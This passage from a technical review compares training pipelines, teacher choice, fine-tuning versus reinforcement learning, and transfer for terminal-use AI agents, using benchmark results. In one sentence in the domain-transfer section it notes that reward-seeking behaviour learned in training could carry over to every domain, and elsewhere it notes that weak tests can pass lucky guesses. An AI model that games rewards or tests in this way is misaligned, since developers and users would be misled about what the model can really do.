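All three 32B models started as Qwen3-32B. Raoof and colleagues' starting score is higher probably because they took the better result from two harnesses.

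Nemotron-Terminal-32B is still 11 points below its teacher, which scored 38.2% in the same harness. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a report on reasoning models, concludes that imitating a strong teacher works very well but surpassing the teacher takes large-scale reinforcement learning. That may also be true of terminal agents, but the more immediate problem for Nemotron-Terminal-32B is catching up with its teacher.

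More rollouts help less if they repeat the same tasks. When Raoof and colleagues generated extra rollouts for the same instructions, scores stopped rising between 31,600 and 100,000 rollouts. They then had a language model rewrite 997 questions about the Tezos cryptocurrency into more than 21,000 variants. With the variants in the mixture, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 5.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 over the same range. The variants contain no new underlying problems, so varying the wording seems to help once the original questions run out.

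*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes TerminalHorizon, which uses a small number of demanding tasks. Its pipeline extends each accepted task so the new work depends on earlier results. Fine-tuning on 2,852 rollouts from 1,535 of these environments improved results on 12 benchmarks of coding, office work and general reasoning.

*LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) reports Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores of 4.8%, 12.4% and 18.5% for fine-tuned models with 4, 30 and 32 billion parameters. The smallest model then went through preference optimisation, a method between imitation and reinforcement learning. It attempted each of 602 environments twice, and the developers paired better rollouts with worse ones. Training on these pairs makes the better rollout more probable relative to the worse one. The usual form of this method treats a rollout as a single response, so LiteCoder-Terminal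 uses a variant that accounts for the changing state of the machine.

The model here learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, but the set of attempts is fixed. Two attempts per task provide few useful pairs if the verifier only reports a pass or a fail. At a 15% success rate, about 150 of the 602 tasks would have one passing and one failing attempt.

LiteCoder-Terminal's developers included this stage partly to test whether their verifiers give a useful training signal. Ivison and colleagues ran full reinforcement learning on the same 602 environments. Their 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model improved from 49.4% to 56.5% on Terminal-Bench Lite, but only from 20.5% to 22.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a gain within measurement error. The verifiers are therefore usable, but training on most of the other task sets in that comparison produced higher scores.

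### Which rollouts to imitate

The best agent doesn't always produce the best training data for other models. Yang, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned student models on successful rollouts from four models, using 8,100 from each and only tasks that all four had solved.

| Teacher | Teacher's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Mean turns per rollout | Targeted observation ratio | Score of Qwen3-32B student |
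|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 2.5% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 7.3% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 6.5% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 13.4% | 20.6% |

Raoof and colleagues also found, with other models, that the strongest teacher did not always produce the best student. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of their five teachers on the benchmarks, but its student did worst, with 3.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 compared with 8.6% for GLM-4.7's student.

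Yang, Tao and colleagues think the reason is how often a teacher looks before it acts. The targeted observation ratio is the share of a rollout's actions for which the agent had already inspected a related file or folder:

$$\mathrm{TOR}=\frac{\text{actions preceded by a relevant inspection}}{\text{all actions}}$$

In the login-server task, a very strong model might, on its first try, add the signal that makes the server reopen its log, and not test whether logging still works. A student that copies this rollout learns to skip the test without gaining the knowledge that made the test unnecessary for the stronger model.

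To check this explanation, they left the teacher's inspection turns out of the loss, and the 32-billion-parameter student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. But this also removed about 40% of the turns the student could learn from. In a fairer comparison, they left out fewer turns and kept the number equal across three conditions. The student scored 17.2% without relevant inspections, 19.1% without randomly chosen turns and 19.7% without other inspections. This order fits the explanation, but the 1.9-point gap between leaving out relevant inspections and leaving out random turns is less than two of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

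Training on longer rollouts doesn't necessarily produce a better student. For the same hard tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2's shortest successful rollouts produced a slightly better 32B student than its longest ones, 13.9% against 12.7%. Raoof and colleagues nevertheless got their best results by dropping every rollout with fewer than five turns, even when they matched the number of training tokens. The two findings are compatible because a three-turn rollout probably contains no inspection worth copying, while the extra turns in a twelve-turn rollout are often errors and repairs.

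Whether to discard failed rollouts is less clear. In Pi and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B scored 12.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on all 264,000 rollouts for synthetic tasks, but only 5.1% after training on just the 83,000 successful ones. The unfiltered set was about three times as large, so its advantage may come from size. Yang, Tao and colleagues tested this more directly. A 32B student trained on 2,500 failed rollouts from DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 16.1%, about the same as one trained on 8,100 successful rollouts from Claude Opus 4.6. An 8B student trained on the failures scored only 3.5%, so a small model may need examples that reach a correct result.

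Developers also have to choose how much of each rollout to use. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* cut the same rollouts at four lengths, trained Qwen3-8B on each version, and ran each model eight times on every task in Terminal-Bench 1.0.

| Tokens kept per rollout | Training time | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
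| 4,000 | 10 hours | 78 | 24 |
| 8,000 | 22 hours | 97 | 25 |
| 12,000 | 35 hours | 111 | 29 |
| 16,000 | 51 hours | 110 | 26 |

The paper explains the levelling off as a trade-off. A short cutoff leaves out the late stages of a task, where an agent verifies and repairs its work. Training can include these stages if the cutoff is longer, but the model then sees few examples of any one situation because every rollout has a different history by that point. The proposed solution is to train on short beginnings first, then continue only with the later portions to which the resulting model assigns the highest probability. At 16,000 tokens, this raised successful attempts from 110 to 126. Using only half of the long data gave 122 and cut training time by 23%.

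### When fine-tuning should come first

Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned an old and a recent Qwen model on two collections of rollouts. The first had 16,500 rollouts by Qwen 3.6 27B, and the second added data from earlier projects, mostly Pi and colleagues', for a total of 327,000. These are the models' scores on Terminal-Bench Lite before any reinforcement learning, with an early version of the team's harness.

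| Model | No fine-tuning | 16,500 rollouts | 327,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.3% ± 1.0 | 11.5% ± 0.1 | 16.4% ± 2.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 41.9% ± 2.7 | 35.5% ± 4.5 | 31.3% ± 3.5 |

The large collection raised the older model's score by 9 points and lowered the newer one's by more than 10. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, the newer model went from 16.1% to 16.9%. Ivison and colleagues attribute the loss to the weak teachers that produced the older data, and results from other projects support this explanation. In the Terminal-Universe experiments, old recordings also lowered the score of a Qwen 3.5 model, while a stronger model's solutions raised it. Fine-tuning also helped the model behind T1, which is from the Qwen 3.5 series. A recent model can therefore still gain from imitation if the rollouts are better than its own.

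Ivison and colleagues skipped fine-tuning for Qwen 3.5 because of the drop, but they didn't test whether reinforcement learning would have made up for it. A score before reinforcement learning can be a poor guide to the result afterwards, as Yao and colleagues found with their narrow and broad collections of equal size.

The two collections covered different skills. The narrow one came mainly from NL2Bash commands and a set of bug repairs, and its agents hardly ever ran a Python program, ran tests or installed a package. The other was a random sample of a broad collection in which agents did all of these. A third model, trained with reinforcement learning alone, ended with the lowest score. For a weak model such as Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning first is clearly worthwhile, and the breadth of the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than the score right after fine-tuning.

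Raoof and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning it first. Its score rose only from 1.5% to 1.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but from 1.3% to 7.8% on Terminal-Bench Lite. The second result counts against their conclusion that the model could not benefit, though some of that gain may reflect learning the harness's output format.

Three projects report results for Qwen3-8B at each stage, which helps to separate the contributions.

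| Project and benchmark | Untrained | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMax, Terminal-Bench Lite | 5.0% | 9.1% | 17.8% |
| River, Terminal-Bench Lite | 3.8% | 11.3% | 21.8% |
| OpenThoughts-Agent, Terminal-Bench Lite | 1.3% | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| TMax, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 1.1% | 5.3% | 6.4% |
| River, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 2.2% | 6.4% | 9.7% |
| OpenThoughts-Agent, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.5% | 6.7% | 13.5% |

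Fine-tuning accounts for about a third of TMax's total gain on Lite and about nine-tenths of OpenThoughts-Agent's. On the harder benchmarks, it accounts for about four-fifths of TMax's gain and less than half of OpenThoughts-Agent's. These results give no general figure for fine-tuning's share, and one shouldn't expect one, because the value of each stage depends on the other. In Raoof and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning added 0.4 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 without fine-tuning and 6.8 points after it.

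Raoof and colleagues argue that lightly fine-tuned models benefit most from reinforcement learning. They started with a model trained to imitate only 10,000 rollouts. After reinforcement learning, it scored 13.5%, while a model of the same size trained to imitate 100,000 rollouts scored 10.9%. But they don't report applying reinforcement learning to the second model, which would be necessary to test their claim. The gain also depended on the training tasks. With seven of the eight training sets, the lightly trained model scored between 6.4% and 8.6%, close to its starting score.

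The set that worked, pymethods2test, consists of programming puzzles that each require a single Python function, with no navigation between files and no lasting changes to the shell. Raoof and colleagues report that the agent stopped looping through thinking and searching and adopted a short routine of exploring, editing and submitting. It can't have learned much about Linux from these puzzles, so its better score on terminal tasks probably came from working more methodically.

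### River's account of skills and behaviour

Yao and colleagues propose that pretraining and fine-tuning supply skills, meaning the ability to get a single turn right, such as writing a valid search command or installing a package. Reinforcement learning mainly shapes behaviour across turns, such as inspecting before acting or giving up on an approach that keeps failing. In the login-server task, knowing how to use `zgrep` is a skill, while noticing that the current log is too short and going back to correct the report is behaviour. In their account, an agent handles an unfamiliar task by applying general behaviour to the skills it already has, which they call agentic compositional generalization.

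Yao and colleagues tested the prediction that reinforcement learning leaves an agent's skills mostly alone and changes how it combines them. They collected their 8-billion-parameter model's attempts at 589 benchmark tasks before and after reinforcement learning, and used GPT-5.4 to mark which of 60 skills appeared in each attempt. Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning were generally still rare afterwards.

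They then measured how often skills appear together. If skill *i* appears on *n<sub>i</sub>* tasks, skill *j* on *n<sub>j</sub>*, and both on *n<sub>ij</sub>*, the similarity of the two skills is:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i\,n_j}}$$

For example, if one skill appears on 100 tasks, another on 25, and both on 20, their similarity is 20/50 = 0.4. Across all pairs of skills, similarities before and after reinforcement learning had a correlation of 0.83. Yao and colleagues also compared every pair of tasks by the skills the agent used on them, and found a correlation of only 0.27. Tasks that the agent had approached with similar skills before training were often approached with different skills afterwards. Yao and colleagues conclude that the agent kept its skills but reorganised how it used them.

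Both numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. If skills appeared independently of each other, *n<sub>ij</sub>* would be about *n<sub>i</sub>n<sub>j</sub>*/589, and the formula would reduce to:

$$S_{ij}\approx\sqrt{\frac{n_i}{589}\cdot\frac{n_j}{589}}$$

Two common skills would then have a high similarity and two rare ones a low similarity, regardless of whether they were related. The frequency of each skill changed little, so a high correlation was likely anyway, and the 0.83 partly reflects those stable frequencies.

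Yao and colleagues report no baseline for the 0.27 correlation. An agent that attempts the same task twice will often use different skills the second time because it samples its commands at random. Comparing two sets of attempts by the same model would show how far the correlation falls without any training.

In their other test, they compared how well two statistical models predict success. One used the skills in each attempt and the task's category, and the other used the 12 habits from which they chose their rewards and penalties. They scored both by AUC, the chance of ranking a solved attempt above an unsolved one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The habits model's AUC rose from 0.64 before reinforcement learning to 0.74 after it, while the skills model's stayed at about 0.55.

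This could easily be correlation without causation, because a hard task makes an agent both fail and repeat itself. One of the 12 habits is ending on an error without declaring the task done, which comes close to describing failure.

The comparison is also biased against skills. In the hypothesis, a skill means getting a step right, but GPT-5.4's labels record only whether the skill appeared. A search command with the wrong pattern counts the same as a correct one, so the labels leave out most of what would make a skill useful for predicting success. The skill labels also contain GPT-5.4's errors, while simple rules identify the habits exactly. Grading individual commands as right or wrong would better test whether skills matter.

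Changing a habit and measuring the effect on the score gives stronger evidence than showing that the habit predicts success. Yao and colleagues found that penalising repetition helped but rewarding checks did not, although the two habits predicted success almost equally well. At least one habit therefore affects success, but they could not have identified which one from the predictions alone. Better support comes from their finding that training in only two domains also changed the agent's habits in others.

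Imitation clearly shapes behaviour too, so the roles of the two methods are also less distinct than the hypothesis suggests. Models that imitated only the first 4,000 tokens of each rollout tended to stop early, and Yang, Tao and colleagues' student models did better when they imitated a teacher that inspected its environment. River's account seems plausible for a small model that has already learned the basic commands by imitation. All of the skill analysis comes from one such model, so it is weak evidence about larger models or models that start reinforcement learning without imitation first.

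### New capabilities or more reliable old ones

Ivison and colleagues instead conclude from TMax that reinforcement learning "teaches the model new capabilities". They point to gains on other kinds of tasks and in other harnesses. The trained model also worked out how to use the terminal on geometry problems, which the original model had not done. But River's hypothesis also predicts such gains, since better behaviour should help wherever the agent has the necessary skills. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires knowing whether the original model could already solve the new tasks occasionally.

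Researchers usually use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, to measure whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. If training raises the success rate on a task from 20% to 80%, the single-attempt score quadruples, but the original model already had an 83% chance of solving the task at least once in eight attempts. If the original rate is practically zero, extra attempts don't help, and success after training is meaningfully new.

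In 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues applied this measure to mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often solved more problems. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made existing solutions more likely, while imitating a stronger teacher could add new ones.

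Several later papers disagree. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on varied problems. It solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt, so the earlier runs may have been too short or too narrow. Wen, Liu and colleagues objected that a model given hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained model still outperformed the original, even with many attempts. This objection should matter less for terminal tasks, where a lucky guess rarely passes a good set of tests, though it may well pass a weak one.

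Yao and colleagues build on another reply, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, whose title states that language models "learn new skills in RL by composing old ones". Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught a model simple operations on text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. The model learned to combine operations in ways it had not practised, while imitation on the same kind of problem worked much less well. On this view, a new combination of old skills counts as a new capability, which removes much of the disagreement between River and TMax.

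Long tasks make it even harder to tell whether training has added a new ability or made existing ones more reliable. Suppose a task has ten dependent steps and the untrained model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task in about 0.1% of attempts and has only a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 80%, the model completes the task in 11% of attempts. Someone who tests the agent a few times might think it had gained a new ability, although training only made each step more reliable.

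We can't tell from TMax's published scores how much of the gain is of this kind, because they are averages over three runs. More attempts per task can reveal more, as in the comparison of cutoffs for imitation. Raising the cutoff from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens produced 42% more successful attempts but only 21% more tasks solved at least once in eight tries, so much of that improvement was greater reliability on tasks the weaker model could already solve.

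A similar test for reinforcement learning would run the model 100 times on each of the 89 tasks, both before and after training. This would take only 17,800 attempts, about a seventh of the number in one standard TMax training run. It would show which tasks the model never solves in 100 attempts before training, and whether it solves any of them afterward.

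## Transfer to new tasks, harnesses and longer horizons

Most users care more about whether an improvement carries over to their own work than about whether it counts as a new ability. Their tasks may come from a domain the training set barely covered, run in a different harness, or take ten times as many turns as the training tasks. An agent can handle one of these changes but fail at another, so each needs to be tested separately.

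### New domains

Yao and colleagues tested transfer between domains by leaving some domains out of training. They sorted their 3,500 filtered TMax tasks into eight domains by the skills required and held some tasks back for testing. They trained their fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on tasks from eight, six, four or two domains. The two-domain run used about 800 tasks, all debugging or systems work.

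| Training | All held-out tasks | Debugging and systems | Six other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 32.3% | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on 2 domains | 49.2% | 48.5% | 49.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on 4 domains | 53.6% | 50.0% | 55.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on 6 domains | 55.2% | 60.8% | 52.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on 8 domains | 53.9% | 53.1% | 54.3% |

The last two columns combine the published single-domain scores, using the task counts that the percentages imply (362 tasks in all). The two-domain model gained 17.2 points in the six domains it was not trained on and 16.2 points in the two it was trained on. Training on all eight domains added nearly 5 more points, about equally in both columns, so the extra gain probably came from having about four times as many tasks rather than from covering the missing domains. It could also be partly chance,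 since each overall score has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

This fits Yao and colleagues' hypothesis that reinforcement learning mainly shapes general behaviour. But unwanted behaviours can also carry over, such as seeking reward, which would help in every domain.

This is also an easy test of transfer, because one pipeline generated all the tasks, one filter selected them, and the agent attempted them all in one harness. The domains overlap too, since repairing a broken service and cleaning up a table both require finding files, writing short programs and reading error messages.

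Ivison and colleagues compared training sets from more than one generator. About 95% of the tasks in SWE-Smith are software engineering, yet training on them raised Qwen 3.5 9B from 20.5% to 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers many other kinds of work. The balanced TMax set reached 29.6%, a difference within measurement error. However, software engineering also makes up more than 60% of TerminalTraj, and training on that set lowered the score to 15.9%. Training on a narrow set of tasks can therefore improve performance on a wider range, but a narrow set with other faults can still reduce it.

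T1's training set is thin in several domains. Scripting, software development, system administration, package setup and version control make up 67.9% of it, while only 3.7% is data science and 1.3% is debugging. T1 still solved all five debugging tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. It did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in data science, scientific computing and mathematics, which Yang and colleagues think may reflect the thin coverage.

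The T1 paper lists machine learning among the areas where failures concentrate, but also reports that T1 solved all three machine-learning tasks. With so few tasks per domain, the results can't show which gaps in the training set matter.

### From generated tasks to real ones

Moving from generated tasks to tasks from another source is a bigger change than switching domains. The table shows Yao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter agent after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. The first row is the eight-domain run, and the others show the final River agent, whose training also penalised repetition.

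| Test | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out TMax tasks | 32.3% | 53.9% | 21.6 |
| Terminal-Bench Lite | 11.3% | 21.8% | 10.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Pro | 13.7% | 23.0% | 9.3 |
| TerminalWorld, verified tasks | 18.5% | 23.0% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 6.4% | 9.7% | 3.3 |

The gain on held-out tasks is at least twice as large as any of the others. The small gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is weak evidence of a gap between generated and real tasks, because most of that benchmark may be too hard for a model of this size. TerminalWorld, whose tasks come from recordings of real terminal sessions, is better evidence. The fine-tuned model scored higher on it than on the other three public benchmarks and still had plenty of room to improve, but the gain was less than half of that on Lite or Pro.

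Gandhi and colleagues saw a sharper contrast in Endless Terminals, where one model gained more than 40 points on generated tasks but about one point on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In an early run with partial credit, Yao and colleagues even saw scores rise on held-out tasks from the training generator while scores on outside tasks fell.

Generated tasks tend to state exactly what the agent must produce, because the tests need to check it. When people give an agent a task, they often leave out file names, change their minds or assume knowledge of how their company works. Even Terminal-Bench, with its hand-written tasks and fixed tests, doesn't measure how an agent handles such requests.

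### Other kinds of work

Ivison and colleagues also tested TMax-9B, their trained version of Qwen 3.5 9B, outside the terminal benchmarks. Training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 46.2% to 55.3%, with standard errors below one point. SWE-bench is fairly close to the training tasks, which include software engineering and debugging. But it uses large, established projects, while TMax's pipeline builds small environments from scratch, so practice on small systems apparently helps with larger ones.

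The other test used problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Access to a terminal helped little until the model had learned to use it well. The untrained model solved 67.5% of the problems without a terminal and 72.2% with one, a difference within measurement error. After training, it solved 93.3% with the terminal.

The gain may come from using the terminal rather than from becoming better at mathematics. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a short program can often find it by checking many cases. Ivison and colleagues don't give a score for the trained model without the terminal. If that score were still near 67.5%, the whole gain would come from using the terminal, but a much higher score would mean that training had also improved the model's own reasoning.

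*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) has been cited as earlier evidence that this kind of training improves general ability. It gives models a code sandbox and finds large improvements across several models and domains, even without further training. It also introduces LLM-in-Sandbox-RL, which trains models inside the sandbox on ordinary problems that don't require an agent.

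Both projects suggest that a general-purpose computer helps with much more than programming. TMax trains on terminal tasks and tests on mathematics, while LLM-in-Sandbox-RL starts from ordinary problems and lets the model discover uses for the computer. LLM-in-Sandbox-RL therefore can't show that practice in configuring servers or repairing files improves anything else. TMax's two tests are more direct evidence of this, but they cover one model and only problems whose answers a program can check. They don't show whether terminal training helps with writing a report or advising a customer.

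### New harnesses

A harness consists of the system prompt, the available actions, the format for calling tools, the form of the observations and the rules for keeping history, according to Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who developed NanoRollout, a program for running many agents at once. A model trained in one harness may have to adjust to changes in all five when it moves to another.

Ivison and colleagues trained TMax-9B in one harness and tested it on Terminal-Bench Lite in four.

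| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMax's own (used in training) | 49.4% | 65.6% | 16.2 |
| OpenHands | 29.0% | 42.7% | 13.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 44.9% | 57.8% | 12.9 |
| Terminus-2 | 37.9% | 46.1% | 8.2 |

The model improved in every harness, by more than twice the standard error even in Terminus-2, where the gain was smallest. Terminus-2 also differs most from TMax's harness in how the model acts, since it takes keystrokes rather than whole commands. The gain in the training harness is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the checkpoint by its score there.

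Training did not make the model less dependent on its harness. The gap between the best and worst harness was 20.4 points before training and 22.9 after. Moving the untrained model from Terminus-2 to TMax's harness raised its score by 11.5 points, more than the 8.2 points that training added within Terminus-2.

Ivison and colleagues present their result as contrary to Wang and colleagues' NanoRollout work, which they cite for the view that training in a single harness does not transfer to others. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as transfer. The TMax model clearly improved in unfamiliar harnesses, but it kept only about half of the gain in Terminus-2.

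River's claim to generalise across harnesses is about its training recipe. Yao and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model in the Endless Terminals harness and their newer Qwen models in TMax's, and the recipe worked in both. This is useful to a developer choosing a harness for training, but it doesn't show that a model trained in one harness works in another.

T1 has been tested only in Terminus-2, the harness it was trained in. Yang and colleagues point out that the commercial models in their comparison were not trained in that harness. T1's 64.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 may therefore partly reflect familiarity with Terminus-2's format, and its lead over some larger models could shrink or disappear in other harnesses.

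### Training in several harnesses

*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) tested in a controlled study whether training in more than one harness improves transfer. Reinforcement learning modestly outperformed supervised fine-tuning in the harnesses used for training, but brought no significant gain in a harness the model had not trained in. The differences between harnesses remained much larger than the gains from training.

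The study also compared two ways of computing the baseline. The choice matters because the same task can be easier in one harness than in another. Suppose a model attempts a task four times in each of two harnesses, and succeeds three times in the easier one and once in the harder one.

| Attempt | Separate baseline for each harness | One pooled baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the easier harness | +0.25 | +0.50 |
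| Failure in the easier harness | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| Success in the harder harness | +0.75 | +0.50 |
| Failure in the harder harness | −0.25 | −0.50 |

With separate baselines, the advantages in each harness average zero. With a pooled baseline, they average +0.25 in the easier harness and −0.25 in the harder one, so part of the update reflects which harness the model was given. Pooling may help when every attempt in one harness fails and some succeed in the other, because it still gives a signal. In the study, neither method consistently performed better in the unfamiliar harness.

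These findings seem to contradict TMax's, but the two experiments differ in at least three ways. TMax measured gains over a model with no additional fine-tuning on terminal tasks, whereas the controlled study measured them over a model already trained by imitation, which may have already acquired many of the skills that transfer. The controlled study also reused a fixed set of training attempts, while TMax's model kept generating new ones as it improved. Finally, the controlled study held out only one harness. TMax's gains in three unfamiliar harnesses ranged from 8.2 to 13.7 points, so the result can depend heavily on which harness is held out. The controlled study suggests holding out each harness in turn.

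*Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) distinguishes learning to do a task from learning to operate a particular interface. In the login-server task, an agent may learn that older logs can be in compressed archives. This is knowledge about the task and should help in any harness. The agent may also learn that the shell remembers the current folder, but this is knowledge about the interface and is wrong in mini-SWE-agent, where each command starts a new process. Training that mostly teaches the interface would raise the score in the harness used for training and could lower it in others.

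If the trained model's extra failures in a new harness are mostly badly formatted commands, a little practice in that harness might fix them. If the commands are valid but the agent makes poor decisions, the training probably taught it less about the task than its original score suggested.

When a model fails a task in its original harness, the method in *Harness-S* (2026) looks for a modified "sibling" harness in which the model does better, then trains the model to keep that ability in the original harness. In Claude Code and OpenClaw, two harnesses that were not part of the method, the resulting model scored lower than in its original harness but did better than a model trained with GRPO on a fixed mixture of harnesses.

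Choosing training harnesses also involves a trade-off between realism and control. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) argues against relying on products such as Codex for training, because they surround the model with safeguards and detailed instructions, and their parts are hard to vary separately. The MiMo team instead builds many "mini-harnesses" from one minimal agent loop and varies the prompt, tools and context management. If a model fails after one of these changes, the developers can see which part it depended on.

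By contrast, FineEnvs' *The ultimate guide to multi-harness RL*, published on Hugging Face, covers training open models inside real harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. This approach seems better for a developer who knows which product the model will run in. Controlled variety is more promising for a model that must work in harnesses that don't exist yet, though the evidence so far supports it only in principle.

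### Harder and longer tasks

Long tasks are usually hard, but a task can also be hard because it needs one insight that the model lacks, and a long task may consist of two hundred ordinary steps that all have to work. Yang and colleagues tested T1 on both difficulty and length, and the results for all three stages of the model help separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning.

| Test | Base model | After fine-tuning | T1 |
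|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, medium tasks | 56% | 58% | 78% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, hard tasks | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 20.0% | 28.3% | 38.0% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 18.9% | 23.6% | 27.9% |

Imitation helped mostly with Terminal-Bench 2.1's hard tasks, and reinforcement learning mostly with its medium ones. This pattern is plausible, because reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on, while in imitation the model can learn solutions from a teacher's rollouts that it would never have found itself. The numbers are small, though, and the 3-point gain on hard tasks amounts to one or two extra tasks.

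Terminal-Bench Hard is a weaker test of transfer than Terminal-Bench 2.1 because its tasks come from TMax and so are generated like the ones T1 trained on. The larger gain on Terminal-Bench Hard suggests that reinforcement learning helps with difficult tasks, but it is weaker evidence that the improvement transfers to new kinds of tasks.

The best evidence about length comes from Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, on which leading models averaged 239 turns per attempt. T1's training attempts averaged about 21 turns by the end of the run. T1 gained 4.3 points on the benchmark, so something it learned seems to carry over to much longer tasks than it usually practised. That gain equals full credit on about two of the 46 tasks, and Yang and colleagues give no margin of error for it. Several of them also helped develop the benchmark.

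The other two runs also suggest a small effect. Training the base model on TMax tasks raised its long-horizon score from 18.9% to 20.3%, and training the fine-tuned model on the unfiltered RST tasks raised that model's score from 23.6% to 25.4%. All three runs improved the score by 5 percentage points or less.

A simple calculation suggests that one might have expected a larger gain on long tasks if training had made the agent more reliable on every turn. Suppose each turn has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the attempt, and training halves this to 0.5%. The success rate then rises from 82% to 90% on a 20-turn task, a gain of about 9 points, and from 9% to 30% on a 240-turn task, a gain of 21 points.

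T1 improved by 14.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but gained less on long tasks. The comparison is imprecise because the two benchmarks use different scoring and the long tasks may also have harder individual steps. Still, it suggests that T1 improved less at the later steps of an attempt, perhaps because its training rarely included such long histories.

Scores on shorter tasks also poorly predict which model does best on long ones. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, below T1's 64.0%, but 37.3% on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, nearly ten points above T1.

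### Knowing when to stop

T1 averaged 94.4 turns per attempt on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 31.5 for the fine-tuned model it started from and 41.1 for the base model. Some of the extra turns must have helped, since T1 solved 13 more tasks than the fine-tuned model. But Yang and colleagues analyzed its failures and found that the other extra turns could achieve little.

T1 failed six tasks by running out of time after 164 to 473 turns, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40 turns on the same tasks. Three other tasks failed because of sandbox errors. T1 passed some of the tests in eleven of its failures, so it had often made progress before getting stuck.

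The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol isn't entirely fair. GPT-5.6 Sol could read up to 120,000 tokens at once and write up to 32,768 per turn, while T1 was limited to 56,000 and 8,192. GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned at medium effort, while T1 ran with explicit reasoning turned off. An agent that can't think at length before acting may have to learn by trial and error what another agent works out in advance, which takes more turns.

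The paper also gives conflicting turn limits. Its description of the test setup allows at most 60 turns per attempt, but its failure analysis says four failures reached a limit of 500. The abstract mentions more than 300 turns per task. An average of 94.4 turns is impossible with a limit of 60, so at least the evaluation in the failure analysis must have used a higher limit. The paper also gives two context limits, 96,000 tokens in one place and 56,000 in the other. It is therefore unclear whether all of T1's published scores come from the same setup, and another team could not reproduce them from the paper alone.

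More turns would probably not have solved most of these tasks, because only four failures reached the 500-turn limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that long attempts help only if the agent can also diagnose problems, recover from mistakes and decide when to stop.

T1's training did little to teach it when to stop, because extra turns carried no penalty and the trainer cancelled the slowest attempts before grading them. If the agent was repeating the same steps without progress in those attempts, the updates did not make that behaviour less likely.

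A length penalty is a poor remedy, because the right time to stop depends on whether further work is likely to help. An agent that has tried the same repair five times should probably change its approach, while one halfway through a long migration that is going well should continue. River's penalty for repeated commands with near-identical output catches the simplest case, but it would miss an agent that tries a slightly different hopeless idea on every turn.

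Developers could measure the problem by recording how often attempts still succeed after 50, 100 or 200 turns. If almost none succeed after 200, lowering the turn limit would save computing time with little effect on the score. If many do, the long attempts are worth the computing time. The average number of turns can't distinguish these cases, because it combines attempts that needed the extra turns with attempts that were going to fail anyway.

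### Smaller gains on stronger models

Reinforcement learning may also add less to models that are already good. Ivison and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model gained only 0.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 9.1 for their 4- and 9-billion-parameter models. On Terminal-Bench Lite, the largest model rose from 74.2% to 77.4%, a gain only slightly larger than its standard error. Ivison and colleagues attribute these small gains to the model's strong starting point. The model belongs to the newer Qwen 3.6 series, whose developers had already improved it greatly.

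Other models that started at a similar level gained much more, so a strong start can't be the whole explanation. Training on RST tasks added 8.2 points to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 14.6 points to T1 on version 2.1. Both runs used PPO and longer tasks than TMax's, though T1 was also much larger and received partial credit.

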